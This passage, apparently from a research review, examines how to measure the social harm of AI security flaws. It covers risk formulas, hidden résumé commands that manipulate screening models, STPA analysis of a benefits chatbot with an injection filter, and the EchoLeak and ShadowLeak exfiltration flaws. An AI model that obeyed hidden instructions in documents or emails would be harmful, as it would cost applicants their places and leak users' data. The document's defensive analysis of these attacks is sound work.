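An applicant's chance of success also depends on what other applicants do. Suppose three of ten equally good applicants get an interview, and a hidden command always works. If one applicant uses it, the honest applicants lose 0.7 interviews on average, because the manipulator already had a 30% chance. If three use it, the honest applicants lose 2.1, which is all they would have had. If eight use it, the loss falls to 0.6 because only two honest applicants remain. An assessor who looked only at the total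 would think the problem was getting smaller, even though neither of those two has any chance of an interview.

Kaplan and Garrick allowed the consequences of a risk to include several kinds of damage, each measured separately. One of their examples, about trains carrying spent nuclear fuel, gives the probability that at least a certain number of people receive at least a certain dose of radiation, which distinguishes a small dose for thousands of people from a large dose for ten. Someone assessing a hiring tool could likewise keep separate figures for employers and applicants, and for different groups of applicants.

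Separate figures matter because people differ in how well they can protect themselves. Kaplan and Garrick count awareness as a safeguard, since a driver who knows about a hole in the road can steer around it. Knowing about hidden text lets a recruiter look for it, but it does little to help an applicant whose rivals might use it.

### A multiplier for people and organisations

Flehmig and colleagues quote a more detailed formula from a 2024 textbook by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher. It adds up the risk from each hazardous event *h*:

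$$\text{Risk}=\sum_h p_h\,c_h\,e_h\,v_h.$$

The four factors are the event's probability ($p_h$), its severity ($c_h$), people's exposure to it ($e_h$) and their vulnerability ($v_h$). If the event is that a screening model obeys a hidden command, exposure depends on how many applicants the model ranks, and vulnerability depends on how badly a lost interview would hurt them. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* includes social and economic conditions in vulnerability, so the formula already covers some social facts. The formula is more a guide to thinking than a way to calculate risk. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) calls a similar equation "notional" and says its multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction". The paper gives the example of a chemical plant, whose owner can reduce the risk by using less dangerous chemicals, building far from towns or giving workers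 protective clothing.

Flehmig and colleagues object that the formula still leaves out how well the AI system, its operators and the organisation fit together. They propose multiplying Kaplan and Garrick's set by a number for "socio-technical alignment" (STA):

$$R=\text{STA}\times\{\langle s_i,\,p_i,\,x_i\rangle\},\qquad \text{STA}=f(\text{technical},\text{human},\text{organisational}).$$

STA is greater than 0 and at most 2, with values below 1 reducing the risk and values above 1 increasing it. The technical score reflects how clearly the system or its developers communicate its task and limits. The human score covers operators' competence, knowledge and trust, and the organisational score covers safety culture and training.

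Flehmig and colleagues apply the idea to two designs of their hydrogen-refuelling facility, whose AI system warns operators of leaks. The first design has few safeguards, and the second adds a component that monitors the AI and one that checks its input data. They argue that the standard equation would typically show a lower risk for the second design, because the AI misses fewer leaks. But operators may not understand the monitor, their work becomes more complex, and the procedures may not cover what to do when the monitor contradicts the AI.

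This is a reasonable worry, but the multiplier expresses it poorly. Multiplying a set of scenarios by a number has no defined meaning, and Flehmig and colleagues say only that the multiplication sign "indicates interaction". If STA multiplies the probabilities, a scenario with a 60% chance can end up with a 120% chance. If it multiplies the damage, poor training makes each accident worse, although the main effect of poor training may be to make accidents more common.

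Flehmig and colleagues also leave the function *f* unspecified. Suppose the three scores use the same scale as STA and are 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Their average is 0.83, their product is 0.375 and the worst of them is 1.5, so depending on the function, the facility's calculated risk could fall by more than half or rise by half. They do require all three scores to be good before STA can fall below 1, which rules out the average and the product here, but many other functions meet that requirement. And because the same multiplier applies to every scenario, it can't be used to decide which scenario to deal with first.

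The hydrogen case is qualitative, so it doesn't settle these questions. Flehmig and colleagues assign no scores and calculate no risks, and they acknowledge that the case does not validate the variable.

With better scenarios, an assessor can do the same work without STA. In an invented version of the case, the AI warns of 90% of leaks in time, and operators respond correctly to 95% of warnings. In all other cases, an automatic emergency shutdown has to prevent an accident. The shutdown is therefore needed in

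$$1-0.90\times0.95=14.5\%$$

of leaks. If the new components raise the share of timely warnings to 97% and the operators respond as before, this falls to 7.9%. But if the extra alarms confuse the operators so that they respond correctly to only 85% of warnings, it rises to 17.6%, and the safeguarded design is worse than the simple one. The two designs break even when operators respond correctly to about 88% of warnings. An assessor can learn all this from the standard equation by asking how operators will respond to the new alarms.

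Flehmig and colleagues themselves say that the social factors act through the probabilities of such steps. An assessor who has already lowered the operators' response rate because of poor training, and then multiplies by a high STA, therefore counts the poor training twice. Flehmig and colleagues also concede that the standard equation can include these factors, but fear that assessors will neglect them without a separate variable. That may well happen, but a compulsory question about what people do at each step would remind assessors just as well, and somebody could check the answer.

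Other recent proposals give organisations a more definite role. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) lowers the expected severity of a harmful action by the chance that somebody detects it in time, multiplied by the chance that they can then repair it. If staff catch 40% of errors in time and can repair half of those, the expected severity falls by 20%. The paper also counts the steps an AI agent takes before anyone reviews its work. With a 1% chance of a harmful action at each step, the chance of at least one is 9.6% after 10 steps and 18.2% after 20. This growth is slightly slower than proportional when the chance per step is constant, although the paper describes it as faster. An organisation can therefore reduce the probability of harm by reviewing work more often, and its expected severity by getting better at repairing errors.

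*CENTRY* (2026) adds up separate risks from datasets, hardware and models, and allows further terms for human oversight and for interactions. The interaction terms would be essential in résumé screening, because a careless reviewer lets no manipulated résumé through if the model has resisted every hidden command. Adding the reviewer's risk to the model's would therefore give the wrong total.

### A worked example

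For a screening tool, the expected number of wrongful shortlistings, meaning applicants who reach the shortlist because of a hidden command, is

$$E=N\times q\times s\times m,$$

where *N* is the number of applications, *q* the share containing a hidden command, *s* the share of commands that succeed and *m* the share of successes that human reviewers miss. The next table gives a value for each. Two come from the studies of hiring described earlier, and two are assumptions.

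| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per year (*N*) | 100,000 | Assumed |
| Share with a hidden command (*q*) | 0.113% | Measured in real résumés by Zhang and colleagues |
| Attack success (*s*) | 60% | Measured in a laboratory by Baxi and colleagues |
| Share that reviewers miss (*m*) | 50% | Assumed |

The figure for *q* comes from the newer of two résumé collections. The detector flagged 1.19% of the résumés in it, and 9.5% of the flagged cases contained commands. Some of the flags may be wrong. The figure for *s* comes from GPT-4o-mini ranking ten equally experienced applicants. Baxi and colleagues counted any improvement in rank as a success and did not model a shortlist, so treating 60% as the chance of being shortlisted is also an assumption. With these values, about 113 résumés contain a command, 68 of the commands work, and 34 of those get past the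 reviewers.

Two measures could reduce this number. A technical one protects the model, and published tests suggest how well that might work. In one set-up in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, a warning in the prompt reduced successful attacks by about 5%. The best-known alternative, combining a warning with marking the résumé's text as data, reduced compliance with hidden commands by about 94% in the tests on Indian job applications. An organisational measure changes what reviewers see, for example by showing them the hidden text instead of only a score. The assumption here is that reviewers would then miss 10% of successful attacks instead of 50%.

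| Case | Attack success | Share missed | Wrongful shortlistings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 50% | 34 |
| Warning in the prompt | 57% | 50% | 32 |
| Marked text and warning | 4% | 50% | 2 |
| Reviewers see hidden text | 60% | 10% | 7 |
| No human review | 60% | 100% | 68 |

In a product like this one, halving any input halves the result, so the formula gives no reason to prefer technical measures over organisational ones, or the reverse. The choice depends on how far each input can be changed, and at what cost. Here the organisational change achieves far more than the weak technical defence and somewhat less than the strong one. Going from good reviewers to none multiplies wrongful shortlistings by ten, and a multiplier capped at 2 could not represent that increase if it started at 1. The absence of review is not unusual either, since Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 figure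 that 21% of companies reject applicants without any human review.

The least certain input is also the organisational one, *m*, the share of successful hidden commands that recruiters miss. Nobody seems to have measured it. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, which involved biased recommendations and no hidden text, participants chose a clearly unqualified applicant in 15% of rounds and followed severely biased recommendations up to 90% of the time. If *m* could be anywhere from 15% to 90%, the expected number lies between 10 and 61. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with the more easily manipulated DeepSeek-V3.2 raises it only from 34 to 48. Using the older résumé collection would lower it to about 12, because hidden commands were rarer there.

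A fall in *m* from 50% to 10% may also be optimistic. Wilson and colleagues found that taking a test of unconscious bias before screening résumés made people 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes for the job. Better information might help more than such a test, but an employer should measure the effect before relying on it.

The formula also treats its inputs as independent, although people may work less carefully with a better tool. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters each assess 44 job applications for mathematical ability. Some received no help, and others received AI recommendations that they knew were right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. Recruiters with the 85% version spent less time on each application and judged applicants less accurately than those with the 75% version. The difference in accuracy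 was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that took confidence into account, not on a simple count of right and wrong decisions. On average, both groups still did better than recruiters without AI.

Such an effect could cancel out a small technical improvement. If the warning in the prompt lowers the attack success rate from 60% to 57%, but recruiters who hear of it miss 53% of successful attacks instead of 50%, the employer has gained nothing. A large improvement is less likely to be canceled out. With marked text and a warning, the expected number of missed attacks would be about four even if reviewers missed every successful one.

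The actual number in a given year can be far from the expected value of 34. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a model follows every hidden command and a 40% chance that it follows none. The average is still 34, but the actual number is either about 57 or zero. That is a reason to keep Kaplan and Garrick's whole curve, especially for an employer that uses one model for all its vacancies.

### The same total, unevenly spread

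If the number of interviews is fixed, each wrongful shortlisting takes a place from an honest applicant. Suppose 80,000 of the 100,000 applicants belong to group A and 20,000 to group B. The groups could lose the 34 places roughly in proportion to their size, or group B could lose most of them, for example because people who hide commands tend to apply for the same jobs as members of that group. These numbers are invented.

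| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread: places lost | 27 | 7 | 34 |
| Even spread: places lost per 10,000 applicants | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Uneven spread: places lost | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| Uneven spread: places lost per 10,000 applicants | 1.3 | 12.0 | 3.4 |

An assessor who reports only the total would rate both cases as equally risky, even though in the uneven case a member of group B is almost ten times as likely to lose a place as a member of group A.

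Even the total harm can be wrong if the groups differ in vulnerability. Suppose a lost place means one extra month of unemployment for someone in group A and three months for someone in group B. The even spread then causes 48 months of unemployment (27 × 1 + 7 × 3), and the uneven one causes 82 (10 × 1 + 24 × 3). An assessor who used the average vulnerability of all applicants, 1.4 months, would calculate about 48 months in both cases. The error arises because the people most exposed to the harm are also those whom it hurts most. It disappears if the assessor applies Hendrycks's formula to each group separately and then adds the results:

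$$\text{total harm}=\sum_g \text{places lost}_g\times\text{months per lost place}_g.$$

The corrected total of 82 months still doesn't show that group B, a fifth of the applicants, bears 72 of them. Someone who cares only about total unemployment could accept that, while someone who cares about fairness would probably consider it worse than 82 months spread evenly. We can't settle that disagreement by calculation, but both people need the figures for each group, one to get the total right and the other to judge how it is distributed.

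Subtracting harms from benefits can hide even more. If the tool saves recruiters 5,000 hours a year, an assessor who converts everything to money may report a large net benefit. But the saved hours go to the employer, not to the applicants who lost interviews.

### Harms that resist a number

Some consequences have no natural unit of measurement. An honest applicant accused of cheating may lose nothing measurable, because the employer might have rejected them anyway, but the accusation is still humiliating. Barach recognises this in the design of a résumé detector, noting that "a false positive against a real candidate is itself a harm".

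Assessors often describe such harms with adjectives. According to a Hoover Institution paper on quantitative risk analysis, a qualitative assessment generally produces descriptions such as "small", or a statement that one risk is bigger than another. These descriptions avoid false precision, but an assessor can't use them to add a small indignity to a moderate financial loss.

An assessor can instead count the people affected without first deciding how serious each harm is. At the rates Zhang and colleagues found, their detector would flag about 1,190 of 100,000 résumés, about 165 of them wrongly. If the employer accused and rejected everyone flagged, it would prevent at most the 34 lost places in the example. If hidden commands were the only concern, this policy would make sense only if the employer considered one lost place worse than about five false accusations, which it can decide without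 putting a monetary value on humiliation.

Sometimes even that comparison is unnecessary. Deleting hidden text before the model reads the résumé is better on both counts than accusing people, whatever weight the employer gives each count.

Lost trust is harder to include in the total because there is no common unit for a half-point drop on a seven-point trust scale and a lost interview. Justified distrust should not count as a harm at all. A sensible assessment therefore reports the change in trust separately, along with whether the system still deserved to be trusted. A manager might overlook a change that isn't part of the total, but an invented figure in euros could mislead more, since people would add it to real losses and forget where it came from.

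### Counting one harm twice

Kaplan and Garrick wanted no event to appear in more than one category of scenario. Long chains of impacts make this difficult. A single hidden command can produce an altered ranking, a loss of control, an unfair decision and a lost opportunity, and catalogues of AI harms may list all four. An assessor who entered the 34 cases under all four headings would report 136 harms, although only 34 people had lost a place.

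The remedy is to trace each scenario from the attack to a person and count a harm only where someone is worse off. The altered ranking is an intermediate step that hurts nobody until somebody acts on it. One person can still suffer two harms. If the attack also published the applicant's home address, that needs its own entry.

An assessor can also count the same financial loss twice. Suppose a displaced applicant loses €5,000 in wages and the employer pays the full amount in compensation. The payment moves the loss from the applicant to the employer. An assessor who enters both the lost wages and the payment reports €10,000 of harm instead of €5,000.

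Assessors can also count the benefits of defences twice. In the worked example, marking the text and adding a warning would alone prevent about 32 wrongful shortlistings, and showing reviewers the hidden text would alone prevent about 27. These add up to 59, but there were only 34 to prevent. Once the marks and warning are working, the better review prevents fewer than two more, so a manager looking for savings might cancel it. If the employer later switched to a model that ignored the marks and warning, the review would again prevent about 27.

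## Methods and rules for assessing social harm from security flaws

These calculations all start from scenarios that somebody has already thought of. To find scenarios that people overlook, safety engineers use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which builds on a theory of accidents that the engineer Nancy Leveson proposed in the early 2000s. Leveson argued that complex systems can fail even when every part works as designed, because nothing keeps the whole system within safe limits. STPA therefore examines who controls what and how that control can go wrong.

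### STPA in a benefits office

Suppose a benefits office runs a chatbot that reads claimants' wage slips, tenancy agreements and doctors' letters, then tells them what is still missing and when it is due. The chatbot also writes a summary for the caseworker who decides the claim. A filter checks each document for prompt injection before the chatbot reads it. This example is invented, but the four steps for analysing it are those that Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, take from the STPA handbook.

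The analysts begin with losses, meaning violations of something a stakeholder values. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) identify losses by listing everyone affected, including people who never use the system, and asking what each could lose. A claimant could lose income, and a former partner whose address appears in a tenancy agreement could lose privacy. *E-LENS* (2025), which applies STPA to AI ethics, also counts a loss of fairness, so the office could include wrongful refusals that fall mainly on one language group.

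The first step also covers hazards, which are states that have not yet hurt anyone but could in bad conditions. One hazard is that a claimant's file lacks a document the claimant has sent. Reversing this hazard gives the constraint that every document sent must reach the file. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives constraints for advanced AI in the same way, and one of them requires safeguards to match or exceed a model's actual capabilities at all times. This example shows a limit of the method, which is that a reversed hazard specifies what must be true but not how to achieve it.

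In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what directs each part of the system and what information comes back.

| Controller | Control action | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | Set targets and the filter's strictness | Number of claims closed |
| Caseworker | Grants or refuses a claim, or asks for more documents | The chatbot's summary |
| Filter | Passes or blocks a document | None |
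| Chatbot | Tells the claimant what is missing and by when | Documents and replies |

As the last column shows, nobody learns when the filter blocks a genuine document, and the managers' count of closed claims includes the wrongly refused ones. Control can also shift from people to the AI system. Rismani and colleagues point out that when a hospital requires doctors to follow an AI alert, the alert in effect controls the doctors. The chatbot would control caseworkers in the same way if they had three minutes per claim and had to justify every departure from its summary.

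The third step is to look for unsafe control actions. An action can be unsafe in four ways.

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing | The filter does not pass on a genuine doctor's letter |
| Wrongly given | Hidden text in a document makes the chatbot say that an incomplete file is complete |
| Mistimed | The caseworker asks for the letter again after the deadline |
| Wrong duration | The office suspends a payment to examine a suspicious document and keeps it suspended after clearing the document |

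The last step explains how each of these could happen. Perhaps the blocked letter is in Turkish with an English translation underneath, and the filter has learned to associate a change of language with injection. The developers decided not to notify claimants, for fear of helping attackers. The caseworker sees no letter and assumes that the claimant forgot it. In STPA, this is an incorrect "process model", a false picture of what is being controlled. To address these causes, the office could notify the claimant, show the caseworker "blocked" instead of "missing", and extend the deadline until a person has read the letter.

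### What a list of attacks leaves out

Security teams more often work from catalogues of attacks. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025), a large recent one, lists 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. A tester using it would probably plant hidden text in a document and find the false message about a complete file. The other three examples in the table need no attacker, so the tester would have no reason to look for them. If the filter blocked the Turkish letter during the test, the tester might even count that as a success.

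Chang and colleagues object that older catalogues, such as MITRE's and OWASP's, leave out harmful content, and they add 25 categories of it. These categories help with a chatbot that produces abuse, but they would not help the claimant with the missing letter, because a polite refusal contains no harmful content.

A catalogue has the advantage of listing tricks that could make the chatbot wrongly call a file complete, such as putting instructions in an image. STPA leads analysts to ask what would happen if the chatbot made this mistake, but it doesn't supply the tricks. The office would benefit from using both, starting with STPA to decide which outcomes matter.

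Doshi and colleagues give an example of a privacy breach without an attacker. A calendar assistant moves meetings when appointments clash. A user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the assistant discloses the appointment when it emails coworkers about the moved meeting. Doshi and colleagues turned the resulting requirements into rules for ordinary software to enforce outside the model. For example, an email must exclude data that its recipient should not see, and every change to an event must trigger one email to each attendee.

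They then described the assistant in Alloy, a language whose software checks every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. The software quickly found a sequence that leaked private data when the rules were left out, but found none when they were included, and the assistant could still reschedule meetings. This guarantee applies to a simplified description, and would hold in a real assistant only if somebody had correctly labelled each piece of data as private or public. In the benefits office, similar rules could prevent a claimant's document from triggering an email or a payment, but they could not stop the assistant from writing a false summary.

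### Studies of STPA

Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three AI systems: an early-warning system for sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin pump, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They identified 14 possible losses and classed only two as threats to life or health. Seven concerned performance, money or reputation, and five were social, such as loss of privacy, creativity or diversity.

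One hazard in the sepsis case was that a clinician could misread an alert and misdiagnose the baby. An audit of the model's accuracy would not have revealed this hazard, because a clinician can misread alerts even when the model performs acceptably. In one scenario for the image generators, an analyst lacked the time to review a dataset before launch. In another, the people who built the model had no way to communicate with those who had collected the data.

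These findings are plausible, but nobody analysed the same systems with a different method for comparison. The lead author carried out the analyses, and for the sepsis system relied mainly on one published article and a preliminary meeting. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the analysts' values affect the result, and that analysts are free to leave social factors out of the diagram. An organisation can therefore use STPA to consider discrimination, but the method does not ensure that it will.

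*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to software that uses a language model to help perform STPA. The hazards it identifies include unlogged model calls and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. An office that asked a language model to assess its chatbot would therefore need to protect the assessment from the same kind of attack.

The best comparison of STPA with other methods predates language models. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 students into three groups. Each group used STPA on one system, fault trees on another, and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) on a third. The systems were train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision warning. With fault trees, engineers start from an accident and work back through the events that could combine to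 cause it. With FMEA, they ask how each component might fail.

| | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all safety requirements reported | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of requirement types covered | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Average time in minutes | 116 | 94 | 88 |

The first row, which Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call "recall", gives shares of the requirements the students wrote down, since its three figures add up to 100%. Nobody knew how many requirements there were to find. STPA took longest but still produced about 10% more requirements per minute than FMEA. The sessions lasted two hours, so the students using STPA may have run out of time. The experiment offers modest support for using STPA on a benefits chatbot, because it had only three group reports for each method and its tasks included no social harms.

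### Threats sorted by stakeholder

A quicker approach is to take a list of threats and ask whom each one affects. *Mapping LLM Security Landscapes* (Pankajakshan, Biswal and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal for language models, uses a matrix to match OWASP's ten main risks to three groups: developers who adapt a model, developers who build on another company's model, and end users. Prompt injection affects all three. The paper acknowledges that stakeholders include people who may not know that language models exist, but leaves them out of the matrix. The paper also mentions recruitment as a use but doesn't assign job applicants to a group.

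To rate a risk, Pankajakshan and colleagues score a set of factors from 0 to 9, average the scores into a likelihood and an impact, and combine the two. They apply this method to an invented university assistant with access to records of students' income, race and gender. They rate prompt injection as a high risk, with a high likelihood and a moderate impact.

The impact score averages four technical factors and four business factors, which include privacy violations, fines and lost reputation. On OWASP's standard scale, exposing one person's data scores 3 and exposing the data of millions scores 9. Since privacy is one of eight factors, this difference changes the impact score by only 0.75 points unless the assessor changes the weights. The written analysis of prompt injection also has no entry for a student who misses an exam because the assistant gave the wrong date.

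An assessor could add a row for non-users and score harm to people separately from harm to the business. To fill in that row well, the assessor would need to talk to non-users. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, cite a study of the American AI industry which found that companies rarely consult non-users, and that they usually consult stakeholders late and mostly about matters of commercial interest.

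The matrix does rank risks, which STPA does not. Flehmig and colleagues note that researchers use STPA to identify risks, not to evaluate them. An office that listed forty unsafe control actions would still need to estimate the likelihood and damage of each to decide which to address first.

### The score for EchoLeak

Software companies usually rank flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns the answers to eight questions into a score from 0 to 10. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot scored this way, required no click from the user. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), researchers at Aim Security sent an email that made Copilot retrieve other data from the organisation and encode it in a request the attacker could see. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no known attacks on customers.

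Microsoft and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave the flaw CVE-2025-32711 different scores. The table is based on GCVE's public record of the flaw, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

| Question | Microsoft | NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Where can the attack come from? | Network | Network |
| How complex is it? | Low | Low |
| Does the attacker need an account? | No | No |
| Does a user have to act? | No | No |
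| Does it reach beyond the flawed component? | Yes | No |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | High |
| Loss of integrity | Low | None |
| Loss of availability | None | None |
| **Score** | **9.3** | **7.5** |

Most of the gap comes from the fifth question. Changing only that answer would raise NIST's score to 8.6, and the answer on integrity accounts for the remaining 0.7. NIST's own score is the sum of two parts, one for how easy the attack is and one for its impact:

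$$8.22\times0.85\times0.77\times0.85\times0.85\;+\;6.42\times0.56\;\approx\;3.89+3.60,$$

which CVSS rounds up to 7.5. The 0.56 stands for a "high" loss of confidentiality, and it is the same for every organisation. A company that stored canteen menus and a women's refuge that stored its residents' addresses would both see 7.5.

CVSS lets each organisation adjust the score. If the refuge declared that a loss of confidentiality would be catastrophic, NIST's 7.5 would become 9.3. The official definition covers catastrophic effects on the organisation or on people associated with it, such as employees and customers, but it is unclear whether that includes a resident's child who appears in the files. The published record doesn't include this adjustment because Microsoft and NIST cannot make it for the refuge.

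CVSS is a poor guide to indirect harms. Suppose a hidden command in a résumé changes a ranking of applicants. If an assessor enters no loss of confidentiality and a low loss of integrity, and keeps NIST's other answers, the score is 5.3. The assessor could justify a high loss of integrity, which would raise the score to 7.5, but the definition of "high" refers to serious consequences for the affected component, which does not include the applicant.

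Newer scoring schemes only partly address social harm. CVSS 4.0, published in 2023, has a field for human safety, but it concerns physical injury. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry by Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, lists EchoLeak's CVSS 4.0 score as "pending analysis". A 2025 OWASP draft for scoring AI agents adds agent features such as autonomy, memory and tools, which affect how much damage is possible but do not describe whom it would hurt.

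The US cybersecurity agency CISA uses a decision method that covers public well-being, including financial and psychological harm. In its public entry for EchoLeak, CISA rates only three other factors: whether anyone has exploited the flaw ("none"), whether attackers could automate its exploitation ("yes") and how much technical control it gives them ("total"). CISA leaves each organisation that uses the software to assess the effect on public well-being.

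None of these scores indicates whether a victim could discover the attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a related flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. The stolen data was sent out from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's browser and the employer's monitoring software might show no trace of it. In STPA, this would count as missing feedback, and the remedy would be for the provider to share its logs.

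### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act is the main law that requires attention to both security and people's rights. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and continue doing so while the system is in use. Article 15 requires the system to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter its use, output or performance.

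Article 27 adds a fundamental-rights assessment, which certain deployers must complete before first using a high-risk system. They must describe which groups the system is likely to affect, what specific harms those groups face, how people will oversee the system, and what will happen if the harms occur, including how people can complain. This duty applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It does not cover most private employers, even though the Act classes résumé screening as high-risk.

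Lawmakers have postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and public benefits, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The benefits chatbot may count as high-risk under the Act, which covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for benefits. But the Act exempts systems that perform only a "preparatory task", unless they profile people, and the office could argue that summarising documents is preparatory. A critic using STPA could reply that if hurried caseworkers nearly always follow the summary, it in effect decides the claim.

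Where the Act applies, separate organisations can end up covering security and rights in separate documents. The provider's engineers will probably write about resistance to attack, while lawyers or data-protection staff at the benefits office write about claimants. The provider must tell the deployer about cybersecurity and known risks, and the deployer must take this information into account. But no article explicitly requires anyone to repeat a fairness test while the system is under attack. The provider could report that 3% of injections succeed, and the office could report that refusals are evenly spread among language groups. Both reports could be accurate even if the system fails mostly for Turkish speakers when it is attacked.

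The voluntary frameworks contain a similar division. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, first published in 2023, organises the work into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. It lists security evaluation and fairness and bias evaluation as separate items under "measure", so an organisation can complete both without comparing the results. Kroll and colleagues observe that the framework is deliberately flexible, so each organisation has to work out how to apply it.

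ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system affects individuals, groups and society, including through foreseeable misuse. A related standard, ISO/IEC 42001, separates this impact assessment from the ordinary risk assessment but requires the organisation to consider the impact assessment's results when assessing risk. The benefits office could adopt this useful rule without seeking certification. It could also have the same people attend the discussions for both assessments.

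### Lessons from past disasters

An organisation can carry out any of these assessments and ignore the result. Kroll and colleagues studied why organisations overlooked known dangers before disasters in spaceflight, aviation, nuclear power and finance. They describe six recurring faults: underestimating risk, rewarding growth over safety, constantly rushing, suppressing bad news, assuming that safe parts make a safe system, and shifting responsibility onto operators.

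Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023, is an example of an organization suppressing bad news. An internal test showed that rising interest rates would endanger the bank, and the risk department responded by changing its model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, losses linked to rising rates set off a run on the bank. A security team could make the same mistake by dropping the hardest attacks from a test that its chatbot keeps failing.

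Boeing's 737 MAX is a closer parallel to moving a model between deployments. Boeing argued that a subsystem was safe because it had worked in a military tanker, but it behaved differently in the new aircraft, pilots were not told, and two crashes followed. A vendor makes the same kind of argument when it cites its chatbot's good record in a shop as evidence that the chatbot is safe for a benefits office.

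In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the car's software had also failed to recognise the woman. Kroll and colleagues use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they could barely control. A caseworker who signs a refusal based on a false AI summary is in a similar position.

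Kroll and colleagues chose cases that ended in disaster, which makes the faults look more predictive than they may be. Many companies are hasty and reward growth, and most of them do not have a catastrophe. The cases show how these faults can defeat a safety procedure, but not how often they do so.

Kroll and colleagues cite evidence from experiments that appointing an official critic has limited effect if coworkers regard the criticism as a formality. They are more hopeful about commitments made in advance. For example, large internet companies set an "error budget", an agreed amount of downtime beyond which engineers can delay new features. The benefits office could agree beforehand that if the filter blocks more than one genuine document in 200 in any month, a person will review every blocked document until the rate falls. Managers could still override the rule, but they would have to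 do so openly.

### Whether the methods reduce harm

There is very little evidence that any of these methods makes people safer. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted requirements, and Doshi and colleagues checked a formal description. Kroll and colleagues report that there are many competing standards for documenting AI systems, but that few researchers have examined whether the documents improve safety. They warn that this paperwork can become a ritual, and that a detailed analysis may lead people to mistake a passed assessment for a safe system. These warnings also apply to STPA, although Kroll and colleagues recommend studying it further.

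Aviation offers some indirect support for systematic hazard analysis, which it has used for decades while becoming very safe. But airlines also have strict regulators, independent accident investigators and confidential reporting, so nobody can attribute the improvement to the analysis alone.

Assessment is difficult partly because a prevented accident leaves no trace. Kroll and colleagues stress that the absence of problems never proves that a system is safe. An organisation could still run a trial for frequent harms such as wrongful refusals. For example, a national benefits agency could introduce the remedies from its System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) in a randomly chosen half of its branches and leave the others unchanged for six months. Experienced caseworkers who did not know which branch a claim came from would then re-examine a random sample of refusals, including those that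 nobody had appealed.

If 6% of refusals were wrong in the unchanged branches and 4% in the others, the agency would need to check about 1,900 refusals from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need to check more if error rates varied widely between branches. A large agency could check that many, but a small council would have to rely on results from elsewhere.

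## The dispute over whether AI security should cover social harm

An agency that ran such a trial would still have to decide who is responsible for the wrongful refusals it found. The security team chose the filter that blocked genuine letters, but few people would call a mistaken refusal of benefits a security breach. Researchers and governments disagree about whether AI security should cover cases like this. Some want it to include the social harm that attacks and defences cause. Others want to limit it to attackers and what they can do to a system, or to keep security and social harm as separate fields that must exchange findings.

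### Intent as the dividing line

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) separates the two fields by intent. It defines AI safety as avoiding unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about a system's inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. It defines AI security as withstanding intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations, thereby preserving confidentiality, integrity and availability. Under these definitions, bias learned from training data is a safety problem, while prompt injection is a security problem.

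In their example, Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. She can add a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, which Bob can recalculate to check whether noise changed the message. The checksum doesn't protect against Eve, an attacker who can alter the message and calculate a new checksum to match. Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key she shares with Bob to protect against Eve.

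The difference between accidents and attacks also matters when testing an AI system. Suppose a model misreads one document in a million. Ordinary users will hardly ever see the error, but an attacker who learns what triggers it can send similar documents every time. Testing on random documents is therefore a good way to measure the risk of accidents but nearly worthless for attacks. This is probably the best reason for having two specialisms.

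The line between safety and security is less clear for the harm that follows an attack. Lin and colleagues describe an attacker who hijacks a self-driving car and makes it crash. They call the hijacking a security breach and the crash a safety failure. But the attacker may have meant to injure someone, so whether the harm was "unintended" depends on whose intentions count. If only the developer's and owner's intentions count, every harm from a successful attack is unintended, and safety includes much of the harm that security is meant to prevent. If the attacker's intentions count too, a deliberate injury falls outside safety, and it also falls outside the definition of security, which covers the tampering but not the injury.

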